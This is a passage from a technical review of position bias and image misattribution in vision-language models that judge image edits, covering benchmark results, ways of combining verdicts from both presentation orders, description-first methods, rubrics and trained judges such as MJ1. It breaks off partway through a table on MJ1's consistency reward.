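*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) uses a task with a more similar format. Each of its 953 examples has two images that differ in one edited object, such as an elephant replaced by a giraffe, and two captions that differ in one keyword. The model has to choose the right image for each caption and the right caption for each image, and each question is asked with the options in both orders. An example counts as correct only if all eight answers are right.

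With English captions, Qwen3-VL-8B met this standard on 72.3% of examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 71.4% and Gemma 3 12B on 56.9%. Consistent misattribution can therefore affect at most 27.7% of these examples for Qwen3-VL-8B. The true figure is probably much lower, because an example also fails if the model misreads an image or favours a slot even once. This limit does not apply to judging edits, because a faint smear is much harder to notice than an elephant.

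The same design could produce a direct count of cases where the model recognises the difference between the images but still picks the wrong one in both orders. Asking the model to choose a caption for one image tests recognition, and asking it to choose between the two images tests comparison. These are the two halves of the known-answer control described in the section on testing.

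## What does judging every pair in both orders fix?

Judging every pair in both orders stops a model's preference for one position from helping one candidate more than the other. It does not show which candidate the model would have picked without that preference, so the tester has to choose what to do with verdicts that depended on position.

Suppose a benchmark compares editing programs X and Y on ten pairs of edits. In both orders, the judge picks X's edit on four pairs, Y's edit on one, and whichever edit is shown first on the other five. People prefer X's edit on seven pairs, including all five on which the judge picked the same edit in both orders. So the judge's consistent vote for Y is wrong, perhaps because it attributed a smear in Y's edit to X. The table applies four common procedures to these verdicts.

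| Procedure | Calls | Pairs in the result | X's win rate | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 10 | 10 | 65% on average, but anywhere from 40% to 90% | The slot decides five verdicts, and luck decides which program benefits |
| Average of both orders | 20 | 10 | 65% | Five pairs give each program half a win, which pulls the result toward 50% |
| Only verdicts on which both orders agree | 20 | 5 | 80% | Half of the pairs are missing, and the rest may not be typical |
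| Disagreement counts as a tie | 20 | 10 | 40%, with five ties | The ranking depends on how much a tie is worth |

The wrong vote for Y counts in all four results. If a tie is worth half a win, the last procedure gives the same 65% as averaging. The two differ when the judge gives grades or probabilities. For example, the judge in the section on testing chose "left" with probability 0.9 when the clean edit was on the left and 0.6 when it was on the right. Its most likely written verdict is "left" both times, which makes a tie, but its average probability of choosing the clean edit is (0.9 + 0.4)/2, or 65%.

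Judging ten new pairs is sometimes a better use of ten more calls than judging the same pairs in the second order. Suppose the judge always repeats its answers, the programs are about equally good and a share f of pairs flip. Judging n pairs in both orders gives a win rate with variance (1 − f)/(4n), while judging 2n pairs once each, in random order, gives 1/(8n). The second order therefore gives a more precise win rate than new pairs only if more than half of the pairs flip. But the tester needs both orders to see which verdicts depended on the slot, and that matters when the judge is choosing an image for someone.

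### How averaging shrinks a real difference

Averaging narrows a measured lead just as shuffling did in the first section's benchmark example, even if the slot preference is only partial. Suppose a judge ignores the content in a share f of its choices, and then picks the first slot with probability s. In the rest, it picks X with probability p. X's win rate is fs + (1 − f)p when X comes first and f(1 − s) + (1 − f)p when X comes second. The average of the two is

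f/2 + (1 − f)p = 1/2 + (1 − f)(p − 1/2).

The s cancels out, so the average doesn't depend on which slot the judge favours or how strongly. It still depends on f, which multiplies X's lead over an even split by 1 − f. With f = 0.8 and p = 0.9, a 90% preference for X appears as 58%.

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked text models to choose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by language models, showing each pair in both orders. Llama-3-70b picked the first product description 83% of the time and GPT-4 75%. The researchers acknowledged that they did not correct their results for this, so the models' real preferences may have been stronger than the published ones.

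Their example describes a model that picks the first item 80% of the time. If the model always picks the first item when it ignores content, this corresponds to f = 0.6, because half of its content-based choices also fall on the first item. With f = 0.8, it would pick the first item 90% of the time. With f = 0.6, the 90% preference would then appear as 66%.

A tester who knows f can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the measured lead by 1 − f. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare images from two versions of an image generator, showing it each pair in both orders. The version trained with their new method had an average win rate of 57.2%. If that figure averages the two orders and the judge flipped on 10% of pairs, as it did with image edits, the win rate without shrinkage would be about 58%. If the judge flipped on 47%, as it did when predicting website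 tests, it would be about 64%.

This correction assumes that the flipped pairs are like the others, but they are probably closer comparisons, since that is mostly where a slot preference changes the verdict. If so, the corrected figure overstates how often X's edit is clearly better. Keeping only verdicts that agree in both orders has the same problem and, in this simple model, gives the same figure.

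### An average that still disagrees with people

*MEDit-Bench*, the video-editing benchmark, shows how much the result can depend on how the two orders are combined. Against Gemini 3 Pro's edits, professional edits won 55.6% of comparisons when the professional edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. Averaging the two orders gives Gemini a win rate of 62.1%. But if a win has to hold in both orders, Gemini can win at most 44.4% of pairs, because it won only 44.4% of comparisons when its edit came second.

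The benchmark's main text describes the stricter rule, while its supplement says the main results are averages. Applying either rule to these verdicts does not give the 72.8% that the main results table reports for Gemini. The paper also names different Gemini models as the judge in different places, so the table may come from another set of verdicts.

Averaging also didn't bring the judge into agreement with human raters, who preferred the professional edits 57% of the time. The raters apparently always saw the professional edit as video A, though, so their answers may contain some position bias too. Reversing the shrinkage would make the disagreement larger. The judge flipped on at least 35.4% of pairs, so the formula above puts its preference for Gemini's edits at 69% or more.

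The researchers compared individual verdicts with the raters' by running the judge three times, always with the professional edit first, and taking the majority verdict. That verdict matched the raters' 59.9% of the time. Running the judge three times in one order takes more compute than running it once in each order, and it doesn't remove the judge's preference for one slot.

### Why one correction does not suit every comparison

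Measuring the first slot's advantage once and subtracting it from every later result may not replace judging in both orders, because the advantage can differ between systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of how large benchmarks with text judges need to be, had four judges compare each of twelve systems with GPT-4o mini on the same 24 questions, in both orders. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one of them. With so few questions, some of the variation is probably noise.

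Even if a judge's pull toward the first slot is constant, the advantage it gives should vary somewhat between pairs of systems. In the choice model, a pull of b = 0.2 gives a 10-point advantage to a system that is as good as its opponent, but less than 4 points to one that wins 90% of the time.

Suppose two systems are equally good and the tester always puts their answers first. If one has a 25-point slot advantage and the other has none, the system with the advantage gets a win rate 12.5 points higher than it would with balanced orders. Subtracting the same amount from both win rates leaves them 12.5 points apart. In the published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, the median improvement was 7.0 points. Of the audited papers that used a judge to compare systems, only about 16% controlled the presentation order.

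### What a filter gains and loses

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of products, houses, hotels and people to find out what makes a model choose one image over another. They asked about every pair in both orders and marked inconsistent choices so that they could discard them or analyse them separately. When they made irrelevant features of the two images more alike before the comparison, inconsistent choices became more common. Keeping only the verdicts that agree across both orders therefore removes more pairs as the candidates become more similar.

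*When the Judge Acts*, an audit from October 2026, measured the effect of such a filter when a judge selects an image for a user. It used 300 prompts about everyday life and customs in ten countries, each with a pool of three or four AI-generated images that people had rated from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the prompt. The audit showed each pool to the judges in three rotated orders. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, Qwen3-VL-4B always chose the first image, so the rating of the image it returned was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

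| Judge and pool | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Fourth slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, three images | 54.3% | 25.3% | 20.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, four images | 46.0% | 24.7% | 18.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, four images, all four rotations | 52.5% | 20.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, three images | 19.0% | 71.8% | 9.2% | – |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, four images | 54.9% | 39.7% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

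The slot SmolVLM2 picked most often changed from second to first when the pool grew from three images to four. Three rotations of four images do not put every image in every slot, so the row with all four rotations is the fairest measure of Qwen's position bias.

Neither the letters nor the ranking format can be the main cause of Qwen's preference for the first image. Over all pools, Qwen chose the first image in 48.8% of calls in the main test, 51.8% when neutral codes replaced the letters, and 44.8% without the ranking, compared with 27.8% for an even spread. The ranking format may have added a little to the preference.

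The next table shows the gain from different rules for Qwen3-VL-4B. The gain is the average rating of the chosen image minus the average for a random choice from the same pool.

| Rule | Prompts with a choice | Gain over random choice | Chosen image rated below the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 100% | 0.039 | 36.3% |
| Most frequent choice over three orders | 100% | 0.065 | 31.7% |
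| At least two of three orders agree | 80.7% | 0.094 | 24.8% |
| All three orders agree | 40.3% | 0.141 | 16.5% |

Requiring unanimity more than tripled the gain but left 60% of the prompts without an image. On those prompts, Qwen's choice from a single order was slightly worse than random, with a gain of −0.030, so it made sense to reject them. If they were given a random choice instead, the gain over all prompts would be 0.403 × 0.141, or about 0.057, which is less than the 0.065 from taking the most frequent choice. Requiring unanimity is therefore better overall only if a person or another method chooses better than chance on the rejected prompts.

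The best and worst images differed in rating by 0.454 for the retained prompts, compared with 0.404 for the rejected ones. The audit argues that this larger difference left more room for error, so the retained prompts weren't easier. But a larger difference can also make the best image easier to recognise. Qwen's choice changed with the image order on 63% of the prompts with the smallest differences and 54% of those with the largest.

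Asking Qwen in three orders took a median of 10.6 seconds, compared with 3.5 for one order. For this task, the three-order approach roughly matched a simpler method using CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP achieved a gain of 0.069 on all prompts. It scores each image separately, so the order cannot affect its choice.

Requiring unanimity helped much less with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. This judge chose the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly an even share, but its choice still changed with the order on 43% of prompts. Using one order, it beat random choice by 0.097. On the 57% of prompts where its choices were unanimous, that margin rose to 0.118, but the judge also beat random choice by 0.068 on the rejected prompts, so discarding them lost useful decisions.

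Checking that two judges agree does not replace checking that each judge chooses the same image in both orders. Qwen3-VL-4B and SmolVLM2 chose the same image on 59 prompts when both saw the original order, and on these Qwen did worse than random choice, with a gain of −0.060. Both judges favour early images, so they can agree because of an image's position rather than its content.

### Predicting a flip from one order

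If a tester could predict which verdicts would flip when the order is reversed, only those pairs would need a second call. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested this with text judges. The researchers compared their classifier, which reads a judge's internal activations, with one that used the judge's choice, its stated confidence, its scores for the two verdicts and the lengths of the answers.

The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

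| Judge | Pairs that flipped | Activations | Other information | Activations, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The classifiers also worked on the second benchmark without retraining, so they had learned more than the quirks of one set of questions. Noise is unlikely to explain the flips, because repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts.

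The researchers did not test a rule for when to ask again, so it is unclear how many calls the method would save or how many flips it would miss. The method requires verdicts in both orders for training and access to the judge's activations, which excludes closed commercial models. Image judges may also behave differently.

Even perfectly predicting which verdicts flip when the order is swapped would leave many errors. On pairs where the verdict did not flip, the judges matched the benchmark's reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where it did, the verdict from the original order matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time.

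### Mistakes that survive every procedure

A judge that consistently names the wrong side, like the imaginary one in the section on testing, passes all of these checks. It picks the worse program in both orders, so averaging gives that program the better program's win rate, a filter for agreement keeps every pair, and there are no disagreements to count as ties. A perfect method for predicting flips from activations would predict none.

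Discarding pairs where the judge picks a different image after the order is swapped can make consistent mix-ups more common among the remaining verdicts. Suppose a judge confuses left and right in both orders on 5 of 100 pairs and changes its pick on 50 others. The mix-ups affect 5% of all pairs but 10% of the 50 that remain. Qwen3.5 Plus's consistent verdicts on image edits matched human raters only 37% of the time, and this filter would have kept all of them, whether the disagreement came from mix-ups or different preferences.

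## Do visual markers or descriptions written first make the verdict more reliable?

Written descriptions and explicit criteria can make verdicts more accurate, and one kind of criteria has also greatly reduced position bias. Marks drawn on the images have helped some models and hurt others. Accuracy and position bias need separate tests because a judge can pick the better image more often and still favour one position just as strongly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which gives judges explicit criteria, tested both by swapping the images. The studies of marks, descriptions and specialist models discussed below measured accuracy without swapping them.

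### Marks drawn on the images

A model can use a letter, box or coordinate grid to refer to a place in an image. If the coordinates of every grid point include the image number, "smear at (2, 3, 4)" identifies the image as well as the place, which might keep the model from attributing the smear to the wrong image.

In *VLM2-Bench*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested such a grid on pictures paired with edited versions. They printed rows of dots on both images and labelled each dot with its image number and position. They prompted the model to list the relevant objects with their nearest coordinates, compare the same positions in both images and then answer.

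Some of their questions come close to testing for left-right confusion. Each includes one statement that describes the edit correctly, for example that white gloves replaced black ones, and another that reverses it. A model scores only if it accepts the first and rejects the second, so random guessing would score 25%. Without the grid, GPT-4o scored 39% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 43%, while people scored 98%. The score does not distinguish a model that detected the change of gloves but confused the two images from one that accepts every statement, since both would accept the reversed statement.

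The grid made Qwen2.5-VL considerably worse on the edited pairs. In one example, the model misread the coordinates and failed a question it had answered correctly without them. GPT-4o used the grid to correct an earlier mistake. Because the grid came with step-by-step instructions, the results do not isolate the effect of the dots. Without a grid, similar instructions to list the contents of each image and then compare them raised InternVL2.5-8B's performance by over 25%, while a general request to think step by step raised it by 13%.

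Zhang and colleagues also tried cropping the images to the relevant objects. This helped GPT-4o tell whether different photographs showed the same object, but made little difference to the other models. Cropping to faces helped almost none of the models recognise people. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

Marks also change the picture the judge is assessing. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, even an irrelevant sticker could change a judge's grade for an edit. A label in the text before each image avoids this problem.

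### Describing two objects before comparing them

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, found that models often compare two objects wrongly even when they describe each one correctly. They gave eight open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 670 questions about whether two objects in a photograph had the same colour or material. Each model first answered directly, then described each object in a separate call by answering questions such as "What is the color of the frisbee?" in one or two words.

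Under a fixed rule, the objects counted as the same if the words in their descriptions matched, and as different otherwise. For a photograph with a white frisbee and a red dress, seven of the eight models answered wrongly when asked directly, although all eight described the objects as white and red.

Using the models' own descriptions, the rule corrected 66.3% of their 1,679 wrong direct answers. Some of these descriptions were wrong, but the rule could still give the right answer because any two unequal words produce the answer "different". For the 600 questions where the dataset had labels for both objects, both descriptions matched the labels in 71.6% of the corrected cases. So a little under half of the wrong direct answers had two descriptions that matched the labels. The true share of correct descriptions is probably higher, since some of the words that didn't match the labels were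 ones that most of the models agreed on.

When answering directly, the models tended to favor either "same" or "different", much as they can favor "A". Qwen3.5-9B was right on 97% of pairs that differed but only 26% of pairs that matched. When Wu and Latecki asked about each pair in both wordings, the models contradicted themselves on 31% of questions on average. Describing one object at a time avoids this bias because the model does not have to choose between "same" and "different".

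The researchers changed how they presented the objects to test whether a better view would improve the models' accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on the 600 questions with labelled objects.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer from the original photograph | 68.2% |
| Direct answer from enlarged crops, side by side | 69.3% |
| Direct answer with boxes drawn around both objects | 62.9% |
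| Rule applied to the model's own descriptions | 83.8% |

Enlarging the objects raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so poor visibility was not the main problem and boxes had little room to help. That does not explain why the boxes lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and Wu and Latecki did not test the cause. Writing descriptions first still gave better results than answering directly on the boxed photographs, so the thin white lines probably did not hide the colours. The boxes, or the sentence in the prompt that explained them, may have changed the models' bias toward answering "same" or "different". Three quarters of the pairs differed, so a shift toward "same" would lower accuracy.

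### Why the decision works better without the image

Giving a model its own descriptions and asking again worked much better without the image than with it. The next table covers seven models and the questions for which they gave both descriptions. The last column shows how often a model followed its descriptions when they contradicted its direct answer.

| What the model had when it decided | Accuracy | Followed its descriptions |
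|---|---|---|
| The image | 73.2% | – |
| The image and the descriptions | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| A plain grey image and the descriptions | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| The descriptions alone | 88.1% | 99.8% |

The prompt had the same wording with the grey image as with the real one, so the difference in results must come from what the real image showed. With the real image, the models partly returned to their original answers.

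Without an image, these seven models compared the descriptions almost exactly as the rule did. The eighth, LLaVA-1.5, could not reliably compare two written words and scored 45.7%, while the rule scored 77.2% using the same descriptions. Using a rule therefore removes the risk that the model compares the descriptions badly.

The full method, called D³, combines the two results:

p = ½p(image) + ½p(descriptions)

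Here p(image) is the probability the model assigns to an answer from the image, and p(descriptions) is the probability based on the descriptions. The rule's probability is always 0 or 1, so in practice the final answer is the rule's unless a description is missing or the question does not fit the method. In those cases, the final answer is the model's direct answer.

On a larger set of 957 questions, including some the method cannot handle, D³ raised average accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%. That is about as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much larger model, which scored 82.8% when answering directly. D³ took 2.8 times as long as a direct answer. On the original 670 questions, the eight models still made 849 errors in total, 646 from descriptions that led to the wrong answer and 203 from missing descriptions.

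Wu and Latecki also had the models write descriptions and then answer in the same reply. Average accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 72.5%, because losses in the two oldest models, LLaVA-1.5 (21 points) and Qwen2-VL (12 points), offset gains in all of the other six. Those six averaged 80.2%, up from 74.6%, compared with 83.4% under D³. For these newer models, writing descriptions first gave most of D³'s gain, even with the image still in view.

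### From two objects to two candidate images

These experiments compare two objects in one picture, so using the method to judge two candidate images goes beyond what they tested. In the closest test, which placed objects cropped from two photographs side by side, D³ raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 69.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

Most of these questions also cannot detect misattribution. If a model swaps the colours of the frisbee and the dress, it still correctly concludes that they differ. In ARO, a more relevant benchmark, the model chooses between descriptions with the attributes exchanged, such as "a white frisbee and a red dress" and "a red frisbee and a white dress". D³ raised accuracy on ARO from 91.3% to 93.5%. The high starting accuracy left less room for improvement.

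Wu and Latecki found that swapping the answer options "yes" and "no" changed 11.8% of direct answers but only 2.7% of D³'s answers, so D³ depends less on the order of the options. They did not swap the images, so the experiments do not measure a preference for one image slot.

It is also harder to write a rule for judging quality than one for checking equality. A program can easily check that "white" and "red" differ, but it cannot rank a grey smear against a blurred window unless someone has decided how to weigh them. The descriptions must also contain the relevant details. When three models decided from a general caption of the whole image, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 74.3%, even after Wu and Latecki combined the result with the direct answer. Captions of up to 512 tokens mentioned both objects in only 34% to 51% of cases. A similar loss of detail may explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse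 on MIRB when Park and colleagues had it answer about each image separately and then combine the responses.

### Keeping other information out of the description

A model's description of an image can be inaccurate if the model already has text that suggests an answer. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 499 strange images and false text that described what people would normally expect to see. In one condition, the model received the image, question and text together. In the other two, one call described the image, and a second call answered from that description and the text without seeing the image. The describing call received the text in only one of these two conditions.

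| Model | Everything in one call | Two calls, first sees the text | Two calls, first does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Much of the gain came from using two calls, and withholding the text usually helped further. But Kimi did worse when the describing call could not see the text, and Qwen3-VL Instruct did best with everything in one call. The results also depended on the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in one call and 85% with an isolated description, but the other three models tested did best in one call.

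Lai and Huang used single images, not pairs of candidates. When a model compares two edits, the misleading text might be a description of the other edit or an early guess about the winner. Their results are a reason to leave such text out of the call that asks the model to describe an edit, but also a reason to test whether this helps the particular model.

### Explicit criteria

Criteria tell a judge what to look for before it chooses, such as whether an edit follows the instruction and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* generates them in four steps:

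1. Show a model two images and tell it which one people preferred. Ask it five times for criteria that explain the preference.
2. Check whether each set of criteria leads to the image people preferred. If not, have the model revise it up to five times, then discard it if it still fails.
3. Merge the remaining criteria into one organised list.
4. Add this list to the judge's instructions for every new pair.

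About 100 labelled pairs are enough to generate a list of criteria. A guided version adds examples chosen by people, with reasons for each preference, to the prompt that generates the list.

The researchers tested both versions on HPDv3, a large set of image pairs with human preferences, first in the benchmark's original order and then with the images swapped.

| Judge | Criteria | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Gap, points |
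|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Generated | 86.0% | 54.4% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Guided | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | None | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 |
| GPT-5 | Generated | 90.2% | 62.0% | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 | Guided | 93.4% | 84.1% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Generated | 92.2% | 64.4% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guided | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 |

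Ordinary generated criteria reduced the gap by 2.4 to 4.4 points according to the paper's table, though its text gives 3.0 to 4.8. Guided criteria reduced it by 21 to 24 points. In tests by Xian and colleagues, simply telling LLaVA-OneVision to ignore the order made its position bias worse.

The paper does not report which slot held the preferred image in the original order, so the gaps do not show which slot the judges favoured. They also give only a range for how many verdicts changed. If Gemini always chose one of the two images, it changed its verdict on 30% to 47% of pairs without criteria, 28% to 43% with generated criteria and 9% to 19% with guided criteria. Guided criteria must therefore have reduced the number of changed verdicts, but generated criteria may not have.

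The choice model from the section on testing helps separate accuracy from position bias. A rough calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and that the preferred image was always in the same slot. GPT-5's pull toward one slot, b, is then 0.91 without criteria, 0.87 with generated criteria and 0.49 with guided criteria. Its response to the difference in quality, ad, is 1.15, 1.35 and 2.16, in the same order. Generated criteria raised GPT-5's average accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% but barely changed its pull toward one slot.

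With guided criteria, the small Qwen judge averaged a surprisingly high 85%, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, a specialist reward model from the team that created the dataset. The guiding examples came from the dataset's training portion, so the criteria may partly reflect its raters' tastes. The researchers did not measure the order gap on another dataset or test the examples without generated criteria, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other images.

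### Evidence from specialist models

Another approach is to give the judge measurements from models built for narrower tasks. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, by Do, Yoon and colleagues, combines several such models. One detects objects, one describes visual appeal, one measures how much of an image looks distorted, and one scores technical quality. For edited images, another measures whether a face still resembles the original, and another measures how similar the whole image is to the source.

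The procedure runs the specialists, adds their results to the prompt and asks the judge to write an analysis before choosing. This could help a judge that would otherwise miss a distorted hand or a changed face. The researchers tested the procedure on 444 pairs of photo edits and 6,399 pairs of generated images.

| Judge and pairs | No specialists | Judge selects specialists | All specialists | Best combination |
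|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, photo edits | 64.4% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o, generated images | 57.7% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, photo edits | 78.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated images | 61.8% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 62.6% |

The best combinations of specialists added only 0.2 to 3.4 points, and those figures are probably too high. For edits, the researchers tried all 41 combinations of up to three specialists and reported the best score on the same pairs. Gemini's gain on edits was one additional correct verdict, and its accuracy fell by nearly 4 points when it received all the specialists' results.

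More evidence can make a verdict worse. In one example, GPT-4o misjudged which edit had preserved a person's face. It chose correctly when given the face specialist's scores, but returned to the wrong choice when the researchers added more specialists.

Specialists helped more when the judge rated one image at a time. On ImageReward, the best combination raised the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's from 0.32 to 0.41. Do and colleagues suggest that comparisons need specialists that assess two images directly, since none of theirs chose between the two candidates.

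The program that runs the specialists tracks which file each score belongs to, but once both scores are in the judge's prompt, the judge can still assign one to the wrong image or favour an image because of its position.

### A full procedure for one pair

The following procedure combines separate descriptions, explicit criteria and a rule. Suppose the instruction is again to remove a parked car from a street photograph. The file edit_1 has a grey smear where the car stood, and edit_2 shows clean road there.

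1. **Name the edits.** A program randomly calls edit_1 "Heron" and edit_2 "Maple" and saves the match.
2. **Choose the criteria.** The tester writes three questions. Is the car gone? Is there a mark or blur where it stood? Has anything else changed?
3. **Describe each edit separately.** Each call contains the original photograph, the instruction, the questions, and one edit with its name. The model reports that the car is gone from both edits and nothing else has changed, but Heron has a grey mark on the road.
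4. **Ask questions with known answers.** The tester asks in both calls whether there is a bicycle by the fence, which there is, and a dog on the pavement, which there isn't. In another call, the model must find a faint grey patch that software has painted on a copy of the original.
5. **Compare the descriptions.** A rule counts the failed criteria. Heron has one and Maple has none, so Maple wins. Equal counts produce a tie.
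6. **Find the file.** The program looks up Maple and returns edit_2.

If the criteria are too complicated for a rule, a language model can compare the written descriptions without the images. The tester should then swap the descriptions and ask again.

| Step | What it can prevent or catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate descriptions | Features of one edit entering the description of the other, and a preference for one image slot | A smear that the model overlooks or invents |
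| Known-answer questions | A model that cannot detect faint marks or says "yes" to everything | A mistake about the particular smear in this pair |
| Comparison by rule | A preference for a letter, or a verdict that contradicts the descriptions | Differences outside the criteria, or one flaw mattering more than another |
| File lookup | The model naming the wrong file | An error in the program's saved match |

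A wrong description is the main remaining risk. If the model reports a real smear 80% of the time and invents one on a clean edit 5% of the time, independently for each edit, the rule chooses the clean edit on 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs and the smeared edit on 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. The other 23% are ties. If the model rarely detects the defect, as happened with GPT-4o-mini on restored edits in the check by Huang and colleagues, most pairs would be ties.

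Swapping the order of the two edits cannot reveal these mistakes, because the model describes each edit in a separate call and receives the same input in either order. The tester also needs to compare the verdicts with human choices or known defects.

Some differences in quality are also hard to describe. Both edits might leave a clean road, but one might have slightly unnatural light that people notice and the three questions do not cover. The rule would then return a tie. The tester could add a question about lighting, ask a person, or have a judge compare the two images directly in both orders. A direct comparison might detect the difference, but it would bring back position bias for those close pairs.

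## Can a judge be trained to check its claims and ignore the order?

Training has made judges more accurate and less dependent on image order. Rewarding consistency may also reduce occasional left-right confusion. But correcting systematic confusion requires rewarding correct answers, because a judge that mixes up the two images in both orders is already consistent. The two main examples of trained judges are MJ1 (Kumar and colleagues, March 2026) and VisionQ-Judge (October 2026).

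### How MJ1 reaches a verdict

MJ1 writes its whole judgment in one reply, with both candidates in view. For the two edits of the street photograph, the five steps would look like this:

1. Observations: the judge describes the original photograph, then each edit. Edit A shows clean road, and edit B has a grey smear.
2. Claims: it lists what each candidate claims, for example that the car is gone.
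3. Verification: it compares each claim with its observations.
4. Evaluation: it compares the edits on set criteria, such as following the instruction and preserving the rest of the photograph.
5. Scores: it grades each edit from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The second and third steps suit written answers better than images. A written answer might include the claim that a photograph contains three cars, which the judge can check. An edited image contains no written claims, so the judge has to write them itself and then compare them with other text it wrote. If it wrongly wrote in step 1 that the smear was in edit A, the later steps would build on that mistake.

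### Why the observations come first

Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge normally writes its scores when it is paying the least attention to the images. *Look on Demand* (2026) explains why attention would fade. Each new token divides a fixed amount of attention among all earlier tokens. The number of image tokens stays the same while the text grows, so the images' share shrinks. If images and text start with equal weight, the images get half of the attention, but only a quarter once the text's weight has tripled.

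Measurements agree with this. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) found that in eight open models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall.

Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted all the image tokens partway through the answer. The table shows accuracy on mathematical problems with diagrams (WeMath), general questions (MMStar) and visual logic (LogicVista).

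| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMStar | 68.0% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% |

In most of their tests, deleting the image after 200 tokens reduced performance only slightly. The figures somewhat understate the reduction, because many answers had apparently ended by then.

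These results support describing the images early, since details that a judge has not taken in by then may never affect its scores. They also suggest that fading attention does little harm once a model has taken in the details it needs. Kumar and colleagues did not measure attention in MJ1, so fading attention is a plausible reason for its design but has not been shown to cause its results. *Remember-R1* (2026) took another approach, slowing the decline by training the model to keep attending to the images.

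### What the prompt gained without training

Kumar and colleagues first tested the five-step prompt on the untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, against a prompt that simply asked for the better response. They used 500 items from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

| Prompt | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Five steps | 66.2% (+3.8) | 55.1% (+1.7) |

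The gain on image editing is 19 answers, which is statistically significant only if fewer than about 95 items were answered correctly with one prompt but not the other. The gain on reasoning is eight or nine answers, which could easily be chance. In the paper's main results, the same model scored 57.3% on the full reasoning set, higher than with either prompt here, so the choice of items or wording can matter as much as the five steps.

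The five-step prompt also lists evaluation criteria, and the open-ended one apparently did not. Some of the gain may therefore come from the criteria, as with the prompts that ask for descriptions before a comparison.

### The reward and the consistency check

Kumar and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. It first learned to imitate example judgments. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 32 judgments of each pair and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

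- Format: up to 0.2 for using the required sections.
- Correctness: 1 if the higher score goes to the candidate that the label marks as better, otherwise 0.
- Consistency: 1 if the preference reverses when the candidates change places, otherwise 0.

To check consistency, the training program swaps the two candidates in the input and swaps A and B throughout the judge's observations, claims and verification. It deletes the evaluation and scores, and the judge writes only those two parts again.

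Suppose the clean edit is in slot A and the smeared one in slot B. The table shows three possible judgments, all in the correct format.

| What the judge does | Scores for A and B | Scores after the exchange | Correctness | Consistency | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the smear in B and follows its notes | 8 and 4 | 4 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Places the smear in B but always scores A higher | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
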